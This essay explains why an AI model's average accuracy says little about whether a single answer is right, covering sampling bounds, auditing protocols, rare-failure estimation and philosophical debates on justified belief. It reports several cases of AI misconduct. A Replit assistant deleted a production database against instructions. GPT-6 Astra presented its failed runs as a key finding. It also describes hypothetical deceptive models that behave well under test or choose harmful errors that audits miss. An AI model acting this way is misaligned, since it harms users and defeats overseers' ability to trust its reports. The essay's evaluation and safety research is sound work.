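# Average accuracy and trust in a single AI output

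## Average accuracy and the single answer

An AI model is usually judged by its aggregate accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct over some stated mix of inputs. But a person who has just received an answer from the model mostly wants to know whether that answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a student who gets stuck on a question while studying for an algebra exam. He asks a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like those behind chatbots), and it answers 42. Bob knows of research in which the model scored 90% on algebra benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. He has to decide whether to believe that the answer to his own question is 42.

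The 90% accuracy figure comes from other questions. Asking the model for an explanation would help Bob less than he might hope, since a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer and can also fail to produce a convincing one for a right answer. Bob lacks single-output trust, which is justified reliance on a particular answer to a particular input.

### What a 90% score measures

Amit and colleagues define correctness as a probability. Write M for the model, f(x) for the correct answer to an input x, and μ for the input distribution, which is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, over which someone takes the average. Then

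accuracy = Pr[ y = f(x) ], where x is a random draw from μ and y is the output of M on x.

The error rate, ε, is one minus the accuracy, so Bob's model has an ε of 0.1. This version assumes that each input has exactly one correct answer, as an algebra question usually does. For tasks with several acceptable answers, or where a nearly correct answer is good enough, Amit and colleagues count an output as correct when its loss is below a chosen threshold.

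The formula has two sources of randomness. The input is drawn at random, and a language model can give different outputs to the same input. Once Bob has fixed his question, only the model's randomness remains. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers x correctly. Aggregate accuracy is the average of p(x) over μ, but Bob cares about the value of p(x) for his question.

An average of 90% is compatible with very different values of p, the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. One model might have a p of 0.9 on every question. Another might have a p of 1 on nine-tenths of the questions and 0 on the rest, so Bob could ask it one of the remaining questions a hundred times and get a hundred wrong answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates these two cases. They run each task several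 times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The model that always fails on the same tenth of the questions scores 1, while the model with a p of 0.9 everywhere scores 0.64. A developer can study a fixed set of failures and route those inputs elsewhere, which is much harder when the failures change from run to run.

Real systems show both patterns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for AI evaluation in February 2026, and NIST's *New Report* describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to do consistently well or consistently badly on a given question. On a task about whether arguments are logically valid, results varied more between attempts at the same question.

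Bob could have worded his question differently, and a model's answer can depend on the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions without changing their meaning and ran 13 models on all the versions, with the models' random sampling switched off. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems in their original wording and 90.5% on average across wordings. Its results conflicted across wordings on about 8% of the problems. Total accuracy can stay the same even when results on individual questions change. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B, a much smaller and weaker model, had an accuracy of 16.9% both on the original questions and when Faghih and colleagues took its most frequent result across wordings. But that most frequent result differed from the original one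 on 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others.

Some of this instability may come from imperfect rewording. Human annotators agreed that the paired questions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases. Each question had several rewordings, so a few bad ones could account for part of an 8% conflict rate. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

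### Which inputs the average covers

A model's average accuracy depends on the mix of inputs it is tested on. Suppose 80% of the questions in Bob's benchmark are plain equations, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 20% are word problems, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. On an exam with equal numbers of each, the same model would average 82.5%. If Bob's question is a word problem, 70% is the most relevant of these figures, but it is still an average over word problems.

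NIST distinguishes two quantities that are often both called accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Bob's question is not in the benchmark, so only generalized accuracy could be relevant to it, and only if his question resembles the ones in the test.

The AI start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, tested the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results on 4,326 searches and judged 91% of them correct in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that the test questions do not reflect what people search for. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark whose makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong during screening. That makes them harder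 than a random sample would be, so the 91% may understate accuracy on ordinary searches. Google also said that the benchmark contains errors. In addition, Oumi marked the answers with its own AI model, whose mistakes could have raised or lowered the figure.

### Averages and guarantees for every input

In statistics, a marginal guarantee is a bound that holds on average over the whole input distribution. A conditional guarantee holds within a stated group of inputs, such as word problems, or, in the extreme case, for each individual input. Some guarantees don't depend on an input distribution. The main example is the soundness of a verifier, a trusted procedure that accepts or rejects a single claimed answer. A verifier is sound if it rejects any wrong answer with high probability, no matter who or what produced it.

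| Guarantee | What it is about | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right at least 90% of the time | A model and an input distribution | On average over the distribution |
| The model is right on at least 90% of word problems | A model and one group of inputs | On average within the group |
| The model gets a verifier to accept at least 90% of its answers | A model, a verifier and an input distribution | On average over the distribution |
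| The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability | A verifier | For every input and every wrong answer |

In the last row, "high probability" refers to the random choices made while the verifier and the model interact, so each check has its own small chance of a mistake. A 90% accurate model can be wrong every time on a particular input, whereas a sound verifier has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer on any input. Amit and colleagues combine the two kinds of guarantee in self-proving models, which produce a correct answer and a proof of it for most inputs, while the verifier catches errors on the rest.

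### Errors that differ in cost and in cause

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the stakes, meaning the loss that follows if a particular output is wrong, vary widely. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting slip the same as deleting someone's files. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

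Oversight means monitoring, verifying or constraining an AI system that people cannot fully trust. Overseers commonly use audits, in which they check a sample of outputs against a trusted judgement. Totals are often easier to check than single decisions. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) note in *Friend or Foe* that an institution can usually see how many people an AI system approved or treated, even when it cannot tell whether each decision was correct.

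That matters most with a strategic model, one that chooses where to err in pursuit of a goal its overseers do not share. Fudenberg and Liang distinguish this risk from ordinary prediction error because better information makes it worse. Suppose a treatment would help half of a group of patients and harm the other half, and a hospital lets an AI system choose which half to treat. With good enough data, a system that shares the hospital's aims picks exactly the patients who would benefit, but a system with the opposite aims can use the same data to pick exactly those who would be harmed. Both systems treat 50% of the group, so checking the treatment rate would not distinguish them.

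### Three people with the same number

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model has to consider many future inputs together. If a 90% accurate model answers a million questions from the distribution the developer tested it on, about 100,000 answers will be wrong. When the errors are about equally harmful, the developer can multiply their number by the harm each one does and compare the total with the benefits, without knowing which answers are wrong. In the extreme case, which Christiano calls low-stakes (*Low stakes alignment*, 2021), no small number of decisions matters much, so the developer needs to consider only average behaviour.

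Many deployments fall outside that case. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, asks evaluators to state in their claims whether a person will review the output. With an assistant, someone approves each output before it takes effect. A developer who accepts a 90% success rate because of that review is relying on users to spot the failures, so the users now face Bob's problem.

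Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent out of a trial. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a catastrophe in 1% of cases behind good behaviour in the other 99%. They also found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, so better models still need these extra measurements.

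Developers use accuracy in another way when they train one model on another model's scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, a learned judge called a reward model scores a language model's outputs, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model's accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this accuracy can be a poor guide to how well training will work.

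Benchmarks for reward models use ready-made pairs of outputs, but during training the reward model scores whatever the language model currently produces. If those outputs differ a lot from the benchmark's, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

The other reason would remain even if the accuracy were perfect. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distance between them. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives all likely outputs scores between 0.500 and 0.501, the language model gets almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, other things being equal. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward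 model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The second proof covers a simplified kind of model in which each possible output has its own adjustable parameter, though experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. Here the developer cares about the model that training produces and has little interest in whether any one score is right.

A person acting on one output is in Bob's position, often with more to lose. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, describe a judge who must grant or refuse bail and has a model's prediction that the defendant is high-risk. The model's guarantees concern its average loss over the population its training data represent. If few people like this defendant appear in those data, the guarantees may not hold in this case. The judge may also have to give reasons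 for setting the prediction aside, and an overall error rate is not a reason specific to the defendant.

The average has some value to someone in Bob's position. If his question is typical of the benchmark and he knows nothing else about it, he can reasonably be 90% confident in 42. But he would be just as confident in every other answer the model gave him, including the wrong ones. To judge whether 42 in particular is right, he needs evidence about that answer, because testing the model on more questions with known answers would only improve his estimate of the average.

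That evidence can be hard to get even when a system appears to offer it. In Oumi's test, Google's system answered that the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, is the Neuse. The correct answer is the Little River, and the system had found the right web page but misread it. Following the link would have exposed that error. But for 56% of the correct answers in the February test, the linked pages did not fully support the answer, so a reader who checked them could not have confirmed it.

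## How an accuracy figure is estimated and what it can rule out

The 90% that Bob read about is an estimate. Developers can't check a model's answer to every input it will ever receive, so they check a sample and calculate how far the sample's error rate could be from the true one.

### From a sample to an interval

Suppose a company's model answers a million customer questions a day. An auditor draws n of these questions at random and runs the model on each, using the same version and settings that customers get. A judge, perhaps an expert on the company's products, then marks each answer right or wrong. The share of wrong answers is the estimated error rate, and the auditor finally puts an interval around it.

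Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives an interval that is valid whatever the true error rate is. If ε is the true rate, ε̂ is the rate in a sample of n independent draws, and g is the margin the auditor wants, then

Pr[ |ε̂ − ε| > g ] ≤ 2 exp(−2ng²).

For 95% confidence, the auditor sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln(40) / (2g²), or about 1.84/g². A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 checks. Because g is squared, half a point takes about 73,800 and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million.

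Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it must hold for error rates near 50%, where samples vary most. An auditor who expects an error rate of about 10% can use the normal approximation and get a one-point margin from about 3,500 checks. But that number also quadruples each time the margin is halved.

The calculation assumes that the sampled inputs match those in deployment and that the judge grades every answer correctly. If either assumption is false, a larger sample does not correct the resulting error. Suppose 1% of the answers are wrong, but the judge accepts a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects 2% of the right ones. The measured error rate will be close to 2.8%, and checking more answers will only make the auditor more confident in that figure.

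An auditor who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it, though measuring the judge's error rates requires a better judge. Subtracting the 2% false-alarm rate from the measured error rate and dividing by 0.78 gives the true 1%. The 0.78 is the judge's detection rate (0.80) plus its rate of passing right answers (0.98), minus one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this correction for automated probes that look for bad behaviour in a model's internal state. The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/0.78², so the auditor needs about 64% more checks for the same margin of error.

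It's also easy to measure the wrong quantity. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan interviewed the leader of a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The team used a language model to continue stories and a classifier that was supposed to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. They collected two labels for each of 100,000 test examples, then realised that the classifier's miss rate on random examples was not the failure rate of the whole system. The system keeps drawing continuations until the classifier accepts one. On a violent prompt that might take 20 draws, which gives the classifier 20 chances to miss an injury. The team reweighted its labels to estimate how often the whole system failed, and could then use the same labels to evaluate four classifiers.

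### When the checks find no errors

A margin of error of one percentage point is of little use if the error rate might be one in ten thousand. For rare errors, auditors often ask how high the rate could still be if none of their checks found an error.

If the true error rate is ε, the probability that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − ε) ≈ −2.996, and for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

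| Clean checks | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per million outputs at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the company's auditor checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors, the model could still be making 1,000 errors a day. A model with that error rate would pass such an audit about one time in twenty. The true number may be far lower, but the audit can't show that. If checking an answer takes a minute, the three million checks in the last row would take one person about 25 working years. Finding one error among the 3,000 answers would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or about 1,600 errors a day.

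Safety targets for critical aircraft systems allow around one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such rates for software. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several independently written programs, because nobody could test precisely enough whether the programs fail independently.

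Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs. With almost no prior information, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Strong confidence in an ultra-low failure rate therefore has to come mostly from other evidence, such as how the program was built.

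AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. This only produces outputs faster, so if human experts have to judge them, the number of labels is still the constraint.

### Using fewer human labels

An obvious way to save labels is to have a second AI model do the marking, but its mistakes then go straight into the estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to remove that bias. An AI judge marks a large sample of outputs, and a human and the AI judge both mark a smaller random sample. With 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimated error rate is

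(average AI mark in the large sample) + (average of human mark minus AI mark in the small sample).

The second term estimates how far off the AI judge is on average. The resulting interval is valid even if the AI judge is poor, as long as the human marks are right and both samples come from the deployment distribution.

The number of human labels saved depends on how often the AI judge agrees with the human. At an error rate of 10%, human marks have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the AI judge disagrees with the human on 3% of outputs, the difference between their marks has a variance of at most 0.03, so a third as many human labels give about the same margin of error.

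The saving from using an AI judge can disappear when errors are rare. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are wrong and the AI judge disagrees with the human on 1%. The difference between their marks then has about ten times the variance of the human marks alone, so the auditor would do better to ignore the AI judge. Later versions of the method avoid this loss by giving the AI marks less weight. Even if the two judges agree on all n outputs in the small sample, by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to 3/n of outputs in general.

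Auditors still need some labels. For models that report what is in an image, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) prove in *From Seeing to Reporting* that outputs alone cannot in general certify which of several reports is more accurate, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs. Agreement between reports is weak evidence, especially when they come from the same model. In a task where GPT-6.1 had to click on the right part of a screenshot, asking it a second time flagged only 17% of its misses. A cheaper second model flagged 61%, though it also flagged more items overall.

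### Having the model's owner do most of the work

The company that owns a model usually has more resources than an outside auditor, but it also has a reason to report a flattering figure. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can use the company's work without trusting it.

Their simplest protocol is a spot check. Suppose the owner claims an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%. The auditor draws about 18,400 fresh inputs and sends them to the owner, who runs the model on all of them and reports which outputs are wrong. If the owner reports more than 3%, the auditor rejects the claim. By Hoeffding's bound, with 95% confidence, at least 4% of the outputs in this sample really are wrong, so an owner who reports 3% or less must have marked at least 1% of the sample falsely. The auditor then picks 300 of the outputs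 at random and evaluates them independently. The probability that none of the 300 has a false mark is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The owner has to submit every mark before learning which ones the auditor will check.

Let g be the gap between the largest inaccuracy the auditor will tolerate in a claim and the smallest one the auditor must catch. The auditor needs O(1/g) evaluations, meaning at most a constant times 1/g, while an honest owner needs O(1/g²). Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also design a more elaborate protocol that needs less communication.

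The auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs, and interacting with the owner cannot reduce that number unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1. The method therefore helps most when inputs are easy to collect but outputs take a lot of work to judge. It certifies only the average, so it would not settle Bob's question.

If a public program generates the inputs, the auditor also needs only O(1/g) of them. The random seed could come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model, so that the owner cannot choose a convenient test set. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. However, the protocol certifies the error rate only on synthetic inputs and does not test whether they resemble real ones. The guarantee also fails if the owner can change the model after seeing the test set.

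The owner and the auditor may honestly disagree about some outputs, such as whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for an average disagreement of κ, which reduces the usable gap from g to g − 2κ. If the gap is three percentage points and the parties disagree on 1% of outputs, the usable gap is one point, and both parties need about nine times as many evaluations. At 1.5% disagreement, the usable gap is zero, and the auditor can no longer tell an honest owner with different standards from a dishonest one.

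### What random tests can tell apart

Random tests are also poor at distinguishing a safe model from one with a rare, serious fault. Two models might give the same outputs except on a share ϑ of inputs, where one behaves harmfully. A tester receives one of the models, runs K random tests and has to say which it is. The tester's advantage is the probability of answering "harmful" when the model is harmful, minus the probability of answering "harmful" when it is safe.

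The tester sees the same outputs from both models unless at least one test falls among the inputs where they differ. Each test has a probability ϑ of falling there, so the probability that at least one of K tests does is 1 − (1 − ϑ)ᴷ, which is at most Kϑ. The tester's advantage can't be larger than that. If the models differ on one input in a million, 3,000 random tests give an advantage of at most 0.3%, so the tester does barely better than a coin toss.

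Srivastava proves a similar limit for testers who choose each test after seeing the earlier results. In the worst case, where harmful inputs are scattered as though at random, these testers are no more likely to find one than testers who choose at random. But real faults often cluster around a topic or a style of prompt, and then a tester who finds one can search nearby, or draw more tests from the inputs with the highest stakes.

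### When deployment differs from the test

An audit can test many outputs and judge them well but still cover the wrong inputs. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of this owner's trips, and the car drives perfectly on clear roads but always fails in snow. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will include no snow. Srivastava's bound implies that any method of using those tests to estimate the failure rate on the owner's trips will have an average error of at least 11 percentage points, either for this car or for one that handles snow well.

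In this example, the remedy is to test the car in snow. The problem is harder when nobody knows which feature of the inputs will matter. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can bound what a model does under the conditions tested, but cannot distinguish between models that behave identically under those conditions and differently elsewhere.

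Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that for a system as complex as a self-driving car, nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs it will receive. A measured failure rate is therefore only a proxy for the real one. It also matters whether errors cluster. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian in one video frame, later processing may correct the error, but misses in several consecutive frames are much harder to correct.

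Burton concludes that a pass rate from black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, is typically not enough to show that such a system is safe. Developers need to combine it with searches for difficult cases, evidence about why the model fails, and safeguards during operation, such as driving more slowly in bad weather.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some researchers have tried to use information from inside a model to estimate failure rates that are far too low to measure by random testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such approach. Its example has an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something catastrophic, such as a doomsday device, and a detector that recognises such suggestions. The aim is to estimate how often the assistant would trigger the detector without having to find an input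 that makes it do so.

The basic method, layer-by-layer activation modelling, treats the assistant and the detector as one long neural network. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers start with a distribution of inputs, approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations, use that to approximate the second layer's, and continue to the last layer. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution gives to "catastrophe". The simplest version describes each layer with a normal distribution that has the right means and covariances. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

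The Alignment Research Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. First, it loses track of how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer recalculates it and checks that the results match. They always do, but if the function is too complicated for the method to follow, the method treats the two results as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

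The other flaw concerns which activations the approximate distribution includes. If it includes combinations that no input could produce, the estimate will be wrong for any network that checks its own activations for consistency. If it excludes them, the estimate equals the exact catastrophe rate on some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists. Finding out whether one exists may be computationally infeasible, and the method then can't express that uncertainty as a sensible small estimate.

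The main reason to pursue such estimates is that a model might be deceptive, behaving well whenever it thinks it is being tested and planning to cause harm later. However good it is at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for real use occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. Testers would never come across that input. But catastrophic plans are complicated enough that a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, so even a rough estimate might distinguish a model that causes a catastrophe once in a trillion inputs from one that essentially never does.

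For this to work, the detector needs some chance of recognising the catastrophe. If a capable model can take harmful actions that the detector can never recognise, the estimate will not include them. False alarms are also a problem, because they could easily be more common than one in a trillion. The model might also misbehave only when it receives a specific input that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. In that case, its failure rate on the testers' inputs would be a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

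When the Alignment Research Center published the programme, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that does rely on finding bad inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the centre's experiments, which used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text. For each pairing of model and text, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model would produce with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

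Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the alteration. If an input is 1,000 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the real one, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton compared this with activation extrapolation, which estimates rare outputs from the pattern of ordinary activations. Their best version of activation extrapolation splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This assumes the two parts vary independently.

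Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, is a clear example. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, although the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The experiments covered only single tokens and text made of independently chosen tokens, so they did not test anything like an AI assistant planning something harmful over many steps.

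Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a problem with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Some methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a new method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new variants of them and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million.

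When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier activation-based method on small models with one and four layers, and roughly tied with it on those with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer.

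Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), use a different approach that works with full-sized models and realistic requests. They estimate the probability that each query in a test set will produce a harmful response, which can be tiny without being zero. They then fit a statistical curve to the largest probabilities and extend it to predict the largest probability in a much bigger set. The predictions held up for sets as much as a thousand times larger, for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

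These forecasts let a developer anticipate some failures that a small trial would probably miss. They assume that future queries will resemble the test queries and that the test set is large enough to reveal the shape of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues did not check the second assumption for each forecast or provide uncertainty estimates. They suggest that developers could track the highest probabilities during deployment and update the forecast as real queries arrive.

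## What an average implies about one output

Suppose thorough testing has established that a medical AI model is 95% accurate. Nine-tenths of its questions are about adults, and it gets 99% of those right. The rest are about children, and it gets only 59% right. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. On average, 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, 41 of them about children. The 95% figure is correct, but a pharmacist who relies on it to trust an answer about a child's medicine is making a bad mistake.

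A model's overall error rate limits how high its error rate can be within a group of inputs. If the group makes up a share w of the inputs and the overall error rate is ε, the group's error rate is at most ε/w, because the group can't contain more errors than there are in total. At an overall error rate of 5%, the model could be wrong up to 50% of the time on a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, and every time on a group that makes up a twentieth.

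By similar arithmetic, a model that is 95% accurate on average can be wrong half the time or more on at most 10% of questions, so it is more likely to be right than wrong on at least 90% of them. But the pharmacist can't tell from the average whether this question is one of them.

### One question, many averages

The pharmacist's question is about both a child and a dose. Suppose the model gets 97% of dose questions right. The test set contained only 12 questions about children's doses, and the model answered 9 (75%) correctly. The pharmacist now has four figures to choose from: 95%, 59%, 97% and 75%.

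A single case belongs to many groups, or reference classes, and the frequency of right answers differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but narrow classes tend to contain too few cases for reliable statistics. With 9 right answers out of 12, for example, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 43% to 95%. If the pharmacist adds more details, such as the drug and the child's weight, the class soon contains only the current question, and whether the AI answered it correctly is still unknown.

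Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of this problem affect all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define it as frequency. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. The answer has one probability of being right given that the question is about a dose, and another given that it is about a child, and there need not be one true probability beyond these. The pharmacist still has to choose one to act on. The choice isn't hard here because checking a dose takes a few minutes, a wrong dose could kill a child, and both figures specific to children are too low to rely on.

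People who compare models face the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164. A programmer who went by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

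A model can rank high on the index and still be unable to do a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models in an earlier round of tests in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on a grading checklist. An average of 65% could mean that a model does 65% of its tasks perfectly, which would be far more useful, or that it does about two-thirds of every task properly. In these tests, every task would have needed revision or rejection if a human had submitted it, so none was done perfectly. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set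 up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The choice of tasks also affects these averages. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, leaving tasks that were still hard for models. The October round had only 11 of them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For someone with a different job, the scores are a rough guide at best.

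### Whether a high frequency justifies belief

Suppose the pharmacist picks the right reference class, and the model is correct 99% of the time within it. Philosophers disagree about whether that accuracy alone would justify believing the model's answer.

Much of the debate goes back to the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is high enough to justify believing that a ticket will lose, you can justifiably believe it of every ticket. Putting these beliefs together, you would believe that no ticket will win, though you know that one will. So we must reject at least one of three plausible principles: that a high enough probability justifies belief, that someone who rationally believes several things can rationally believe them all together, or that rational beliefs never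 contradict each other.

Kyburg rejected the second principle, and rejecting it works quite well for AI answers. Suppose a user combines 14 answers from a 95% accurate model into a report. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 14 answers are right is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. The user might reasonably accept each answer when it comes up without accepting the report as a whole.

Other philosophers reject the first principle, often because of legal examples. L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. A spectator chosen at random is more likely than not to have sneaked in, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. But it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against this person on that evidence alone.

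Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such cases lack individualized evidence, meaning evidence with the right kind of causal connection to the fact in dispute. In one of her examples, a driver swerves at night to avoid a weaving cab and hits a parked car. Six in ten cabs in town that night belong to a company called Red Cab, but the company's share of the cabs has no causal connection to which cab caused the accident. An eyewitness's report of a red cab does have a causal connection, because the colour of the cab normally causes the report. The report can therefore seem like better evidence than the company's share, even if both make Red Cab's guilt equally probable.

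David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) use a related idea, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who blames Red Cab because of its share of the cabs would have done so even if a green cab had caused the accident. They argue that sensitivity matters to courts because of incentives, not for its own sake. If a court punishes people based on the behaviour of everyone around them, obeying the law does little to protect a person from punishment.

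The argument about incentives has little bearing on the pharmacist's case, but sensitivity matters. The model's benchmark score is like Red Cab's share of the cabs, because it would have been the same whether or not this answer was right. The answer may be more like the eyewitness's report. If the model learned the dose from accurate sources, it would have given a different answer had the correct dose been different. If it was guessing, or applying an adult rule to a child, it might have given the same answer anyway. The pharmacist needs to know which of these happened and can't find out from a benchmark score.

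Reliabilists reply that this standard is too strict. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust thermometers and their own memories without special evidence about each reading or recollection, even though both are sometimes wrong. On this view, the pharmacist can be justified in believing a 99% reliable model's answer even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

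This seems right about thermometers, and it would be odd to hold AI models to a completely different standard. But a reliabilist has to say which process produced the belief. It could be asking this model a question, asking it about a dose, or asking it about a child, and each has a different reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998. It is very close to the reference class problem, so we can't use reliabilism to avoid choosing a class.

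The pharmacist can make many decisions without resolving this dispute. Whether to spend five minutes checking a dose depends on how likely an error is and how serious it would be. The dispute matters more to someone like the judge in Shahbazi and Asudeh's bail example, who has to give reasons to a particular defendant.

### Conformal prediction and what it averages over

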